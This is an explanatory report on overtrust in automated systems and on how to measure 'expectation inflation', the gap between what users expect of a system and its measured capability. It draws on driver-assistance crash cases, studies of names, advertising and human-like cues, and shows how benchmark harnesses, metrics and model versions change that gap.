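# Expectation inflation and overtrust in automated systems: how to measure when users expect more than a system can do

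## What does it mean to expect too much of a machine?

Automation is technology that does work a person would otherwise do, such as collecting information, making decisions or steering a vehicle. Examples include autopilots, factory controllers, driver assistance, robots and chatbots. Hardly any of these systems work perfectly, so users have to judge how much each one can do. A user who overestimates a system may give it a task it cannot perform, or stop checking results that need checking. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, usually call this problem overtrust. However, they use the word for several different things, and a method that measures one can miss the others.

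A criminal case shows the differences. In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued a ruling from Zhejiang province against a driver surnamed Wang as a "guiding case". According to The Star's *Drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026), Wang was drunk when he set his car to drive and fell asleep in the passenger seat. A device on the steering wheel imitated the grip of a hand. The car had a Level 2 system, according to Caixin Global's *China's top court rules drivers are liable for cars with assistance systems* (2026). Such a system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. There was no accident. China Daily (2026) reports that the car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, and that passers-by found Wang asleep inside. He received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $580).

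Capability is how well a system performs a stated task under stated conditions. Wang's car could keep to its lane and regulate its speed, but watching for hazards was the driver's job. The car did bring him close to his destination, but one uneventful trip is poor evidence of capability, since a car that crashed on one such trip in a hundred would usually have done the same. Expectation is what a person believes about capability, and trust is an attitude that rests on such beliefs. Reliance is the act of using or following the system, which other people can observe. We know Wang relied on the car because he left the driver's seat, but what he expected is much less clear. He may have thought the car could manage alone and the demand for a hand on the wheel was overcautious, or he may have doubted the car and been too drunk to care. His behavior fits both explanations, so it cannot by itself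 show that he expected too much.

In a common definition, from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the vulnerable position itself. Lee and See put these in order with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. The order matters for measurement because an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet work by hand for lack of time to switch it on. A researcher who defined trust as use would record that operator as distrustful.

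### Calibration, discrimination and specificity

Calibration and resolution are two of the three properties Lee and See use to describe the fit between trust and capability. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust differs where capability differs. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally. From here on, resolution is called discrimination, and it will mostly concern single cases, meaning whether a user can tell the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong.

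A user can be well calibrated about how often a machine is right but poor at discriminating between its likely successes and its likely errors. Suppose a program reads 100 handwritten addresses, 50 neat and 50 messy, and gets 48 of the neat ones and 32 of the messy ones right. Anna expects it to be right 80% of the time on every address. That matches its overall accuracy, but it doesn't help her find the errors. Ben expects it to read all the neat addresses and 80% of the messy ones correctly, so he overestimates the total by ten. If each has time to check half the addresses, and a check always finds the error, Ben checks the messy half and catches 18 of the 20 errors despite his inflated expectation. Anna chooses at random and catches about ten.

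Lee and See divide specificity into two kinds. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between a system's functions and modes, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes a car that shows why a driver needs both. The car is a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Its steering and cruise control are separate functions. Below 65 mph, the cruise control can slow the car for a stationary vehicle if the sensors identify the vehicle as a hazard. Ford designed it not to do so above 65 mph. A driver learns nothing about this limit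 from watching the car steer well for an hour or brake correctly in slow traffic. Ford's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit.

All three properties require somebody to know the system's true capability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many decisions nobody does. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks a decision aid which of two paths to take. The aid correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips and injures their head. Anyone can measure the path's length, but whether it was the right path depends on goals that the hiker may not have settled and that the machine's advice can change. The objection is weak for handwriting or braking, where one can count the errors, and Benk and Sokol accept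 calibration for such well-defined problems. It is much stronger for open-ended advice. They also complain that researchers often measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in the same way, by counting how often users follow a recommendation. That count measures only behavior, so researchers have to infer users' attitudes from it.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley defined the terms the field uses for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give an example of each. The navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers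 and lost their potential benefits.

Lee and See use "misuse" in a technical sense, for inadvertently violating a system's assumptions, as the crew did. Wang's steering-wheel device was a deliberate violation, so it fits the everyday sense of the word better.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber real warnings when hazards are rare. If a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 moments, a warning system that detects nearly every hazard but also sounds in 1% of safe moments will give about ten false alarms for every real one. A user who learns to ignore it is responding to experience. Designers can reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but then it misses more hazards. Ford told investigators that it chose the 65 mph limit because of concerns about false alarms and sudden, needless braking. The limit spares drivers some of these errors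 but leaves a gap that a trusting driver may not suspect.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They thought abuse can promote misuse and disuse. Calling a driver's behavior misuse therefore doesn't establish who was at fault.

### Two accounts of overtrust

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, reports on a 2020 workshop whose participants struggled to find necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust. They agreed that it concerns situations where people expect a robot or automated system to perform beyond its actual constraints. This is close to Lee and See's definition, but it is based on what people expect of the system, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude.

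Wagner and colleagues, whom Aroyo and colleagues quote, instead say that a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss that would follow, or both. In the simplest case, the risk is the chance multiplied by the loss. Suppose a driver knows exactly how often her car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, which is one time in 1,000. She assumes that she would look up in time and at worst dent her bumper, at a cost of $1,000, but the average cost of such a failure is $1 million. She therefore estimates her expected loss at $1 per encounter, when it is actually $1,000. She does not overtrust the car by the capability account, since she knows its failure rate, but she overtrusts it badly by the risk account, where part of her error concerns her own reactions rather than the car.

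A survey that asks how often a system makes mistakes can detect people who underestimate the chance of an error, but not people who misjudge its consequences. In this report, overtrust means trust higher than a system's capability warrants, and misjudging the consequences of an error counts as a separate mistake.

Overtrust also differs from overreliance, which means relying on a system more than serves the user's goal. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) observe that people often use the two words as synonyms. In their framework for driver assistance, overtrust concerns how a driver diagnoses a situation, and overreliance concerns the action the driver then selects. They describe overreliance by the type of action, the benefits the driver expects from it, and the time left for a human to intervene, rather than by what the driver believes the system can do.

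### How belief and behavior come apart

If the NTSB is right about the driver, one of the crashes in its report involved someone who had sound expectations of his car and still relied on it too much. In February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of a highway. The Honda's driver died. The Ford had alerted its driver to look at the road twice in the last 30 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for a second or less and otherwise mostly at the screen that would have shown his route to a charging station. The NTSB attributes his inattention to overreliance and complacency, and cites evidence that he understood the system's functions and limits.

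There is little evidence about what the driver believed. He had bought the car new, it had covered more than 11,000 miles, and he showed knowledge of the system when he spoke with Ford's representatives after the crash. He declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. It is quite possible that he knew he had to watch the road but did not know that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle. In that case, his general belief was accurate but a more specific one was inflated, and a questionnaire about the driver's responsibilities would not have revealed the mistake.

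Conversely, a person can expect too much of a machine without overrelying on it. A nurse might believe that a dose calculator never errs, but still work out every dose again by hand because her hospital requires it. A log of her behavior would show her checking every dose and would not reveal her belief about the calculator.

People can also depend on a system they distrust. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. The faults lowered participants' opinion of its reliability and trustworthiness, but most still did what it asked, even when this damaged property or gave away information. Aroyo and colleagues include the result in their discussion of overtrust, but given how the participants judged the robot, they seem to have complied without much trust. They may have been polite, or assumed that the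 researchers would not let anything serious happen.

Automation bias and complacency often accompany overtrust. Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's advice over other available evidence, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a road-closed sign. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. Usage varies a good deal. Aroyo and colleagues describe automation bias as the belief that technology is more capable than it is, while the NTSB notes that overreliance is sometimes called misuse or automation bias. These habits are worth distinguishing from overtrust because their causes can differ. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A busy person may therefore stop checking a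 machine without ever having overestimated it.

"Expectation inflation" here means that users expect a system to be more capable than it is. The term is not an established one, and it is unrelated to the inflation expectations that economists study. Ben expected 90 correct addresses and the program delivered 80, so his expectation was inflated by ten percentage points. An expectation does not have to rise over time to be inflated, so it can be inflated on the first day of use. A user can also have an inflated expectation without relying on the system or coming to harm. The subtraction makes sense only if the expectation and the measurement concern the same task under the same conditions. If a driver expects a car to "handle the highway," someone has to find out which speeds, hazards and weather the driver has in mind before comparing that expectation with braking test results.

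## Why do expectations rise above what a system can do?

Most people form a view of an automated system before they know its record. They guess from its name, its looks, a few answers or what a salesperson told them. Each of these can raise expectations, but not always beyond what the system can do. If a car brakes for 80% of obstacles and an advertisement raises a buyer's estimate from 40% to 60%, the estimate has become more accurate. To show that expectations are inflated, researchers have to compare them with what the system does, and to show why, they usually have to vary the suspected cause at random, but few studies do both.

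### Names

In late 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five names for Level 2 systems. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers did not mention the car brands or describe the systems (IIHS, 2019, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*). The table shows the share of drivers who thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, from a news report by Sumagaysay (2019, *Study*).

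| Name | Brand | Thought hands-off driving safe | Did the system warn drivers who let go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% | Yes |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% | Yes |
| Driving Assistant Plus | BMW | 27% | Yes |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% | No |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi, Acura | 21% | Yes |

Respondents were randomly assigned which name they heard, so this is experimental evidence that names change expectations. It does not separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from the effect of its reputation, since some respondents had probably read about Tesla's cars.

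Whether the expectations were too high depends on the system. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road, so the 27% were right and many of the others may have expected too little. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering is a hands-on feature, so the 48% were wrong. The answers about napping are easier to interpret, because sleeping at the wheel was unsafe with all five systems. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. The name "Autopilot" seems to have encouraged this false belief in a small number of people.

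Tesla objected that the survey did not represent its owners. That is fair, because few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The survey mostly measured what people unfamiliar with these systems infer from a name, and owners may have a better idea of what the system can do.

A survey can also find inflated expectations without showing that names caused them. AAA Northeast's *Automated Driving Terminology Causes Driver Confusion* reports that 40% of Americans believe partially automated systems can drive a car by themselves. These systems need a driver, so those people expect too much. The page attributes their belief to names such as Autopilot and ProPILOT, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many people would have believed the same of a system with a plainer name.

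Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested plainer names on 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute. One group watched videos of displays with names such as "Assisted Mode" and reminders such as "Please supervise and correct." The other saw names in the style of car marketing, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot," without reminders. The first group answered 73% of questions about their own role correctly, and the second 50%. The reminders may explain much of the difference. Participants could also answer wrongly by expecting too little, for example by thinking they had to keep watching the road with "Ultimate Pilot," a Level 3 system that allows its user to stop watching until it prompts them to take over.

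### Human-like cues

A robot that greets a visitor with "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to answer the same question, or even to process speech. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, use this example to explain expanded inferences, in which people assume that a robot with one human skill also has the skills that accompany it in humans. In particular, they assume that a robot with an advanced skill also has the simpler skills a human would need first. Someone who can ask how you are can also understand your reply, and an adult who can tutor a child will notice if the child starts choking on a toy, but a robot's builders can give it one of these skills without the other.

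Appearance can prompt similar inferences. Malle and colleagues cite research in which a torso, arms and fingers led people to credit robots with abilities such as learning and communicating, while eyelashes, skin and clothing led them to credit robots with feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, call the gap between what people expect of a robot and what it can do "expectation discrepancy." A person who expects a humanoid robot to hold a conversation may notice that it can't and be disappointed, or may not notice and trust it too much. The paper proposes a framework but does not measure the gap's size. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, cite several studies in which a robot's appearance affected what users expected of it, but this effect alone does not show that their expectations were too high.

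Malle and colleagues doubt that stating what a robot cannot do will be enough to correct expectations. People don't read manuals, and a buyer who hears about the limits in a shop still takes home a machine with eyes and a voice. The buyer is used to assuming that people who speak also understand, and may assume the same of the robot without thinking. Someone can therefore sincerely agree that a robot understands nothing and still react to it as if it did. In one study that Malle and colleagues cite, children who had seen a demonstration of a robot's mechanical nature treated it just as socially as children who had not. This is weak evidence about expectations, because people also return a robot's greeting out of politeness or in play. Malle and colleagues regard the effectiveness of disclaimers as an open question that experiments could settle.

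Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, provide more direct evidence that human-like presentation can lead people to use a machine for the wrong tasks. Their 117 participants repeatedly chose either a human or an AI system to solve math problems, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. On easy problems, humans were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On hard problems, humans were right 23% of the time and the AI still 66%, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for hard problems. About half the participants saw an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" without human features. After 60 rounds, 34% of those who saw the human-like AI chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. With ten problems of each kind, using the AI for all of them yields 13.2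 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best strategy.

In this experiment, the extra users of the AI chose it for problems where it was the weaker option. They probably expected too much of it there, although Dreyfuss and Raux inferred this from the users' choices. Dreyfuss and Raux also set the success rates to make such mistakes likely, so the 34% doesn't show how common the mistake is elsewhere.

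Treating a machine like a person can also make expectations too low. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about raising children. All the wrong answers were equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have and others were bizarre. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable mistake, while advice on baby food is not. Afterward, 49% of the parents who saw the more reasonable errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. A bizarre answer from a person would suggest general incompetence, but most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

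### Extrapolation from a few answers

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so users extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this extrapolation the "human generalization function" in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The function takes a question and the answer given by a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and returns a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer another question correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do elementary math, but no more confident that it knows Japanese literature.

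To measure this function, Vafa and colleagues asked people online to estimate how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then let them revise the estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. Most random pairs of questions produced no revision, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 responses in total. BERT also learned to predict revisions fairly well from the text of the questions. Its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people are not simply won over by a few good answers.

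Correct answers did mislead some respondents, though. Those who saw Meta's Llama-2 model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it got wrong. Similarly, those who saw it solve a puzzle about soccer players trading positions became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical one, which it also got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues claim that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in them. They scored eight models by how well people's beliefs about them matched their answers. If a person thinks a model will be right with probability *b*, the score is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average score by the highest possible one. Setting α = 1 suits a user who would use the model if it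 was more than 50% likely to be right, and α = 99 suits one who would require more than 99%. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight at α = 1, with 0.569, and lowest at α = 99, with 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest at α = 99, but only 0.392.

These scores are poor evidence of inflated expectations. Anna's estimate of 80% for every address matched the program's accuracy but did not help her find its errors. She would score about 0.22 at the 99% setting, far below GPT-4's score, although her expectation was not inflated. A low score may therefore reflect trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. This becomes more likely as models improve, because people then have good reason to be confident in most answers. The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's estimates, so only the survey itself is an experiment on people.

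Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people extrapolate by assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. In their tests, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school math problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no worse on the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those, though the effect was only about half as strong as when they predicted a human's performance. A success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one. Someone who reasons this way would expect a chatbot that passes a business school exam to pass a spelling test, but chatbots of that period sometimes failed such tests.

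However, people judge AI differently than they judge other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 participants to estimate the trivia scores of either a person or an AI system of similar accuracy. Actual scores varied across the four topics in much the same way for people and AI, but participants thought an AI's abilities in different topics were much more closely linked than a person's, even after seeing its results. Someone who assumes such a close link will expect too much of the AI in its weak topics and too little in its strong ones.

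The language models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Today's models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, and Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalize differently as they learned more about AI. Two newer papers describe similar errors among professionals. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that practitioners may take strong test results as a sign of progress on untested tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who use language models in place of human participants may see a model answer like a person in one study and wrongly expect it to do so in related ones. Both warnings are plausible, but neither paper measures how often professionals make the mistake.

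### Advertising and media

The best experiment on advertising shows that the way a system is described can inflate what drivers expect of it. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, trained 90 drivers to use Super Cruise under one of two made-up names. Half received materials about "AutonoDrive" that stressed what the system could do, and the rest received materials about "DriveAssist" that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither version contained false information or left out important safety information. But in the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limits quickly and in a flat voice.

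After the training, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking toward the lane. This confidence was too high, because Super Cruise is not a collision avoidance system. After participants then drove the car for about 31 miles, 56% of the AutonoDrive group did not correctly answer that the system could not respond to vehicles beside the car, compared with 16% of the DriveAssist group. All the materials had stated this limit, according to *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a summary from the study's sponsor, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. This supports Malle and colleagues' doubts about disclaimers, at least when everything around the disclaimer suggests the opposite.

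All but two of the 90 drivers still understood that they had to keep watching the road. Early in the drive, the AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 81% of the time and the DriveAssist group 61%. The difference shows greater confidence but not overreliance, because the system allowed hands-free driving. Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. Afterward, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

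Evidence from actual sales is weaker. Singer and Jenness describe a study in which researchers interviewed Boston-area salespeople for six car brands. Many of the salespeople gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems, but the study did not measure what customers came to believe. Ullrich and colleagues describe a driver in China who crashed his Tesla while not concentrating on the traffic. He said its promotion had led him to think he had bought a self-driving car, and other customers reported that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. His account may be true, but after crashing he also had a reason to blame the advertising. Malle and colleagues say that news and entertainment often exaggerate what robots can do, but they don't measure the effect on audiences.

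An experiment by Ullrich and colleagues suggests that secondhand information sometimes matters little. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat with a feeding robot during a four-week trip. Some saw a demonstration of the robot or read other users' reports, but these had little or only a brief effect compared with the robot's run of successful feedings. The results may differ from AutonoDrive's because of what people could learn for themselves. Each successful feeding was evidence about the task the robot had to perform, whereas an uneventful drive gives drivers almost no evidence of how a car would react to a vehicle swerving in from the side. Drivers may therefore go on believing what the training led them to expect.

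## What should expectations be compared with?

Singer and Jenness could call their drivers' confidence too high without measuring Super Cruise, but most comparisons need a number for the system's capability. If a user expects a success rate of *E* and the system's capability is *C*, the gap is *E* − *C*, and a positive gap means the expectation is inflated. The researcher chooses how to measure *C*, and a different choice can make the same expectation an underestimate instead of an overestimate.

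### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A user who expected 85% was 14.7 points too optimistic by the first score and 15 points too pessimistic by the second. Any other expectation between the two scores is also too high by one and too low by the other. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%, that range is almost 48 points wide.

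The set-ups use different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories.

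OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that runs it. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

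OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use them. ARC Prize replied that a standardized approach keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to rank models with the standard set-up, but not to compare users' expectations with the lower score. Someone who uses ChatGPT has the extra settings, so they should expect something closer to the higher score on these games. A programmer whose own software discards the reasoning should expect something closer to the lower one.

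Even when a study names the harness, a system's score can depend on its reasoning effort. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning effort and 62.7% at its maximum, so a user who expected 40% was about 23 points too high for low effort and about 23 points too low for maximum effort. With the adapted harness, effort hardly mattered, and every score was above 96%. Other software can also affect scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so a study can't describe its set-up by naming one feature.

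An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so it is not the share of games the player solves. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. If a user says 85%, meaning that the model will solve 85 games in 100, subtracting either score from that answer is meaningless. The example above applies only to a user who has the scoring rule in mind.

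### Which cases and which errors

Suppose a program examines 1,000 skin lesions, of which 50 are melanomas. It detects 30 of the melanomas and raises ten false alarms. It is right in 970 cases, so its accuracy is 97%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of melanomas it detects, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If a patient expects the program to be "90% reliable", that expectation is seven points too low if "reliable" refers to accuracy, 15 too high if it refers to precision, and 30 too high if it refers to recall. Accuracy is a poor measure for a patient who wants to know whether to trust a clean result, because a program that called every lesion harmless would be 95% accurate.

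Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared people's trust in a real program of this kind with six measures of its performance. Their 418 British participants each saw 15 of its predictions and rated their trust in each one, giving an average of 70 out of 100. In all five experimental groups, these ratings matched only the program's accuracy on the 15 cases the participants had seen, not its overall accuracy, which the researchers had described at the start. Answers to a general trust questionnaire mostly matched the program's recall instead. Whether the same people counted as calibrated therefore depended on how trust and performance were measured.

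A match here means that the statistical test found no clear difference, and Ventura and colleagues warn that the match may be due to chance. The 15 cases were also unusual, because each set included a confident but wrong prediction and others in which the program's own indicators conflicted. Someone who trusted the program exactly as much as it deserved on those cases could still misjudge it in ordinary use.

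Their study also shows how a yardstick can create differences between users. Which set of cases people saw explained about 6% of the variation in their trust, but 31% of the variation in the distance between their trust and the yardsticks. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But part of the increase from 6% to 31% arises simply because the yardstick differs between sets of cases. If two people both report trust of 70, and the program was right in 60% of one person's cases and 80% of the other's, the first person's trust is ten points too high and the second's is ten points too low.

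An average can also hide the conditions in which a system does badly. The address-reading program from earlier was right 80% of the time overall but only 64% of the time on messy handwriting, so Anna's estimate of 80% was accurate on average but 16 points too high for messy handwriting. When errors are dangerous, it may be better to compare expectations with performance in the weaker condition. The absolute worst case is of little use as a standard, because nearly every system fails on some input, so nearly every user would expect too much. Researchers have to name a condition that users meet, such as approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 mph.

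### Uneven performance

A system that does well on one task often does not do well on similar ones, which makes it harder for people to form expectations. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, became the standard demonstration of this. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks an AI system does well and tasks it does badly, which may look equally hard to a person. The researchers gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. On a task chosen to lie outside the frontier, which required combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

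GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experiment doesn't show which tasks are hard for AI today, but performance is still uneven. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The two settings later showed that some of this contrast came from the harness. An apparent weakness in a model can therefore come from the test set-up.

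The reports about GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to explain this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints alongside the perfect score. These are impressions, and nobody can calculate a gap from them. But they are compatible with the score, because ARC-AGI-3 does not test how well a system interprets vague requests. ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

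A researcher who wants a single figure for performance that varies by task has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of coding tasks and 60% of vague requests. For a user whose work is 80% coding and 20% vague requests, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. For a user with the opposite mix, it is 67%. If both users expect 80%, the first user's expectation is 8 points too low and the second's is 13 points too high. A study that used the same benchmark score for both would miss this difference. The choice of test questions can also change how overconfident people look, even when their judgment is the same.

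### The system or the person using it

The 19-point loss in the consultants' experiment was a loss for people working with GPT-4. It doesn't tell us how often GPT-4 would have been right alone. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a simple model of how the two quantities are related. Suppose a worker hands every task to an AI system and checks the results. Let *a* be the chance that the AI succeeds, *c* the chance that the worker catches an error, and *h* the chance that the worker then does the task correctly by hand. The chance of a correct final result is

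*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *h*.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their theory with an AI that succeeds 65% of the time and a worker who succeeds 75% of the time. If the worker catches 80% of the AI's errors, the pair succeeds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 86% of the time. Someone who expects 80% success then overestimates the AI by 15 points and underestimates the pair by six. If the worker catches no errors, the pair does no better than the AI and worse than the worker alone. To beat the worker's 75%, the worker must catch more than 0.10 / (0.35 × 0.75), or about 38%, of the AI's errors.

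This model makes checking look safer than it is, because its workers never reject a correct answer. If a worker instead rejects four in ten correct answers, catches only one error in ten, and redoes everything rejected, the worker and the AI together succeed about 61% of the time, less than the AI alone. Their joint performance therefore depends on the users in the study, and a gap measured with experts may have the opposite sign among beginners.

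Users' expectations should be compared with what they were asked to estimate. Answers to "How often is the program right?" should be compared with the program's own success rate, and answers to "How often will your report be right if you use it?" with the success rate of the user and program together. Overtrust concerns the system, so the first comparison is the relevant one. A worker can judge the program accurately and still overestimate how often the finished report will be right, because they expect to catch more errors than they do.

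### When the model changes

Every leading model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The table follows an imaginary user who kept expecting OpenAI's best model to score 40% on the standard set-up.

| Model | Score reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Expectation of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
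| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 32.2 points too high |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 22.7 points too low |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 30.3 points too low |

A survey from July would have found a large overestimate, but by September the same answers would have been a large underestimate. The July finding would still be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet a journal that published it in November with the headline "Users expect too much of AI" would mislead its readers. When two surveys use different models, a gap that goes from 32 points too high to 23 points too low can also look as if users changed their minds, when in this case only the model changed. To guard against this, researchers can report users' expectations as well as the gap, so that others can compare the same answers with a later model.

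Newer versions don't necessarily do better at everything. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised substantial improvements in understanding what users intend. Less than three months later, Mowshowitz called understanding intent a marked weakness of GPT-6.2 Astra. If both descriptions are right, a user who had learned to rely on the September model's understanding expected too much in November, even though the puzzle score had gone up. Chatbot users may not notice the switch, since the company can replace the model without renaming the product.

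### What a study has to state

How large a gap must be before it counts as inflation is a separate decision. For the gap itself to be interpretable, a study has to state:

- which tasks it used, how it selected them and how much each one counts
- what the score measures, such as accuracy, recall or success under a named difficult condition
- which version of the system it tested, and the dates of both the test and the survey
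- the settings, tools, memory and reasoning effort, and whether the users had the same ones
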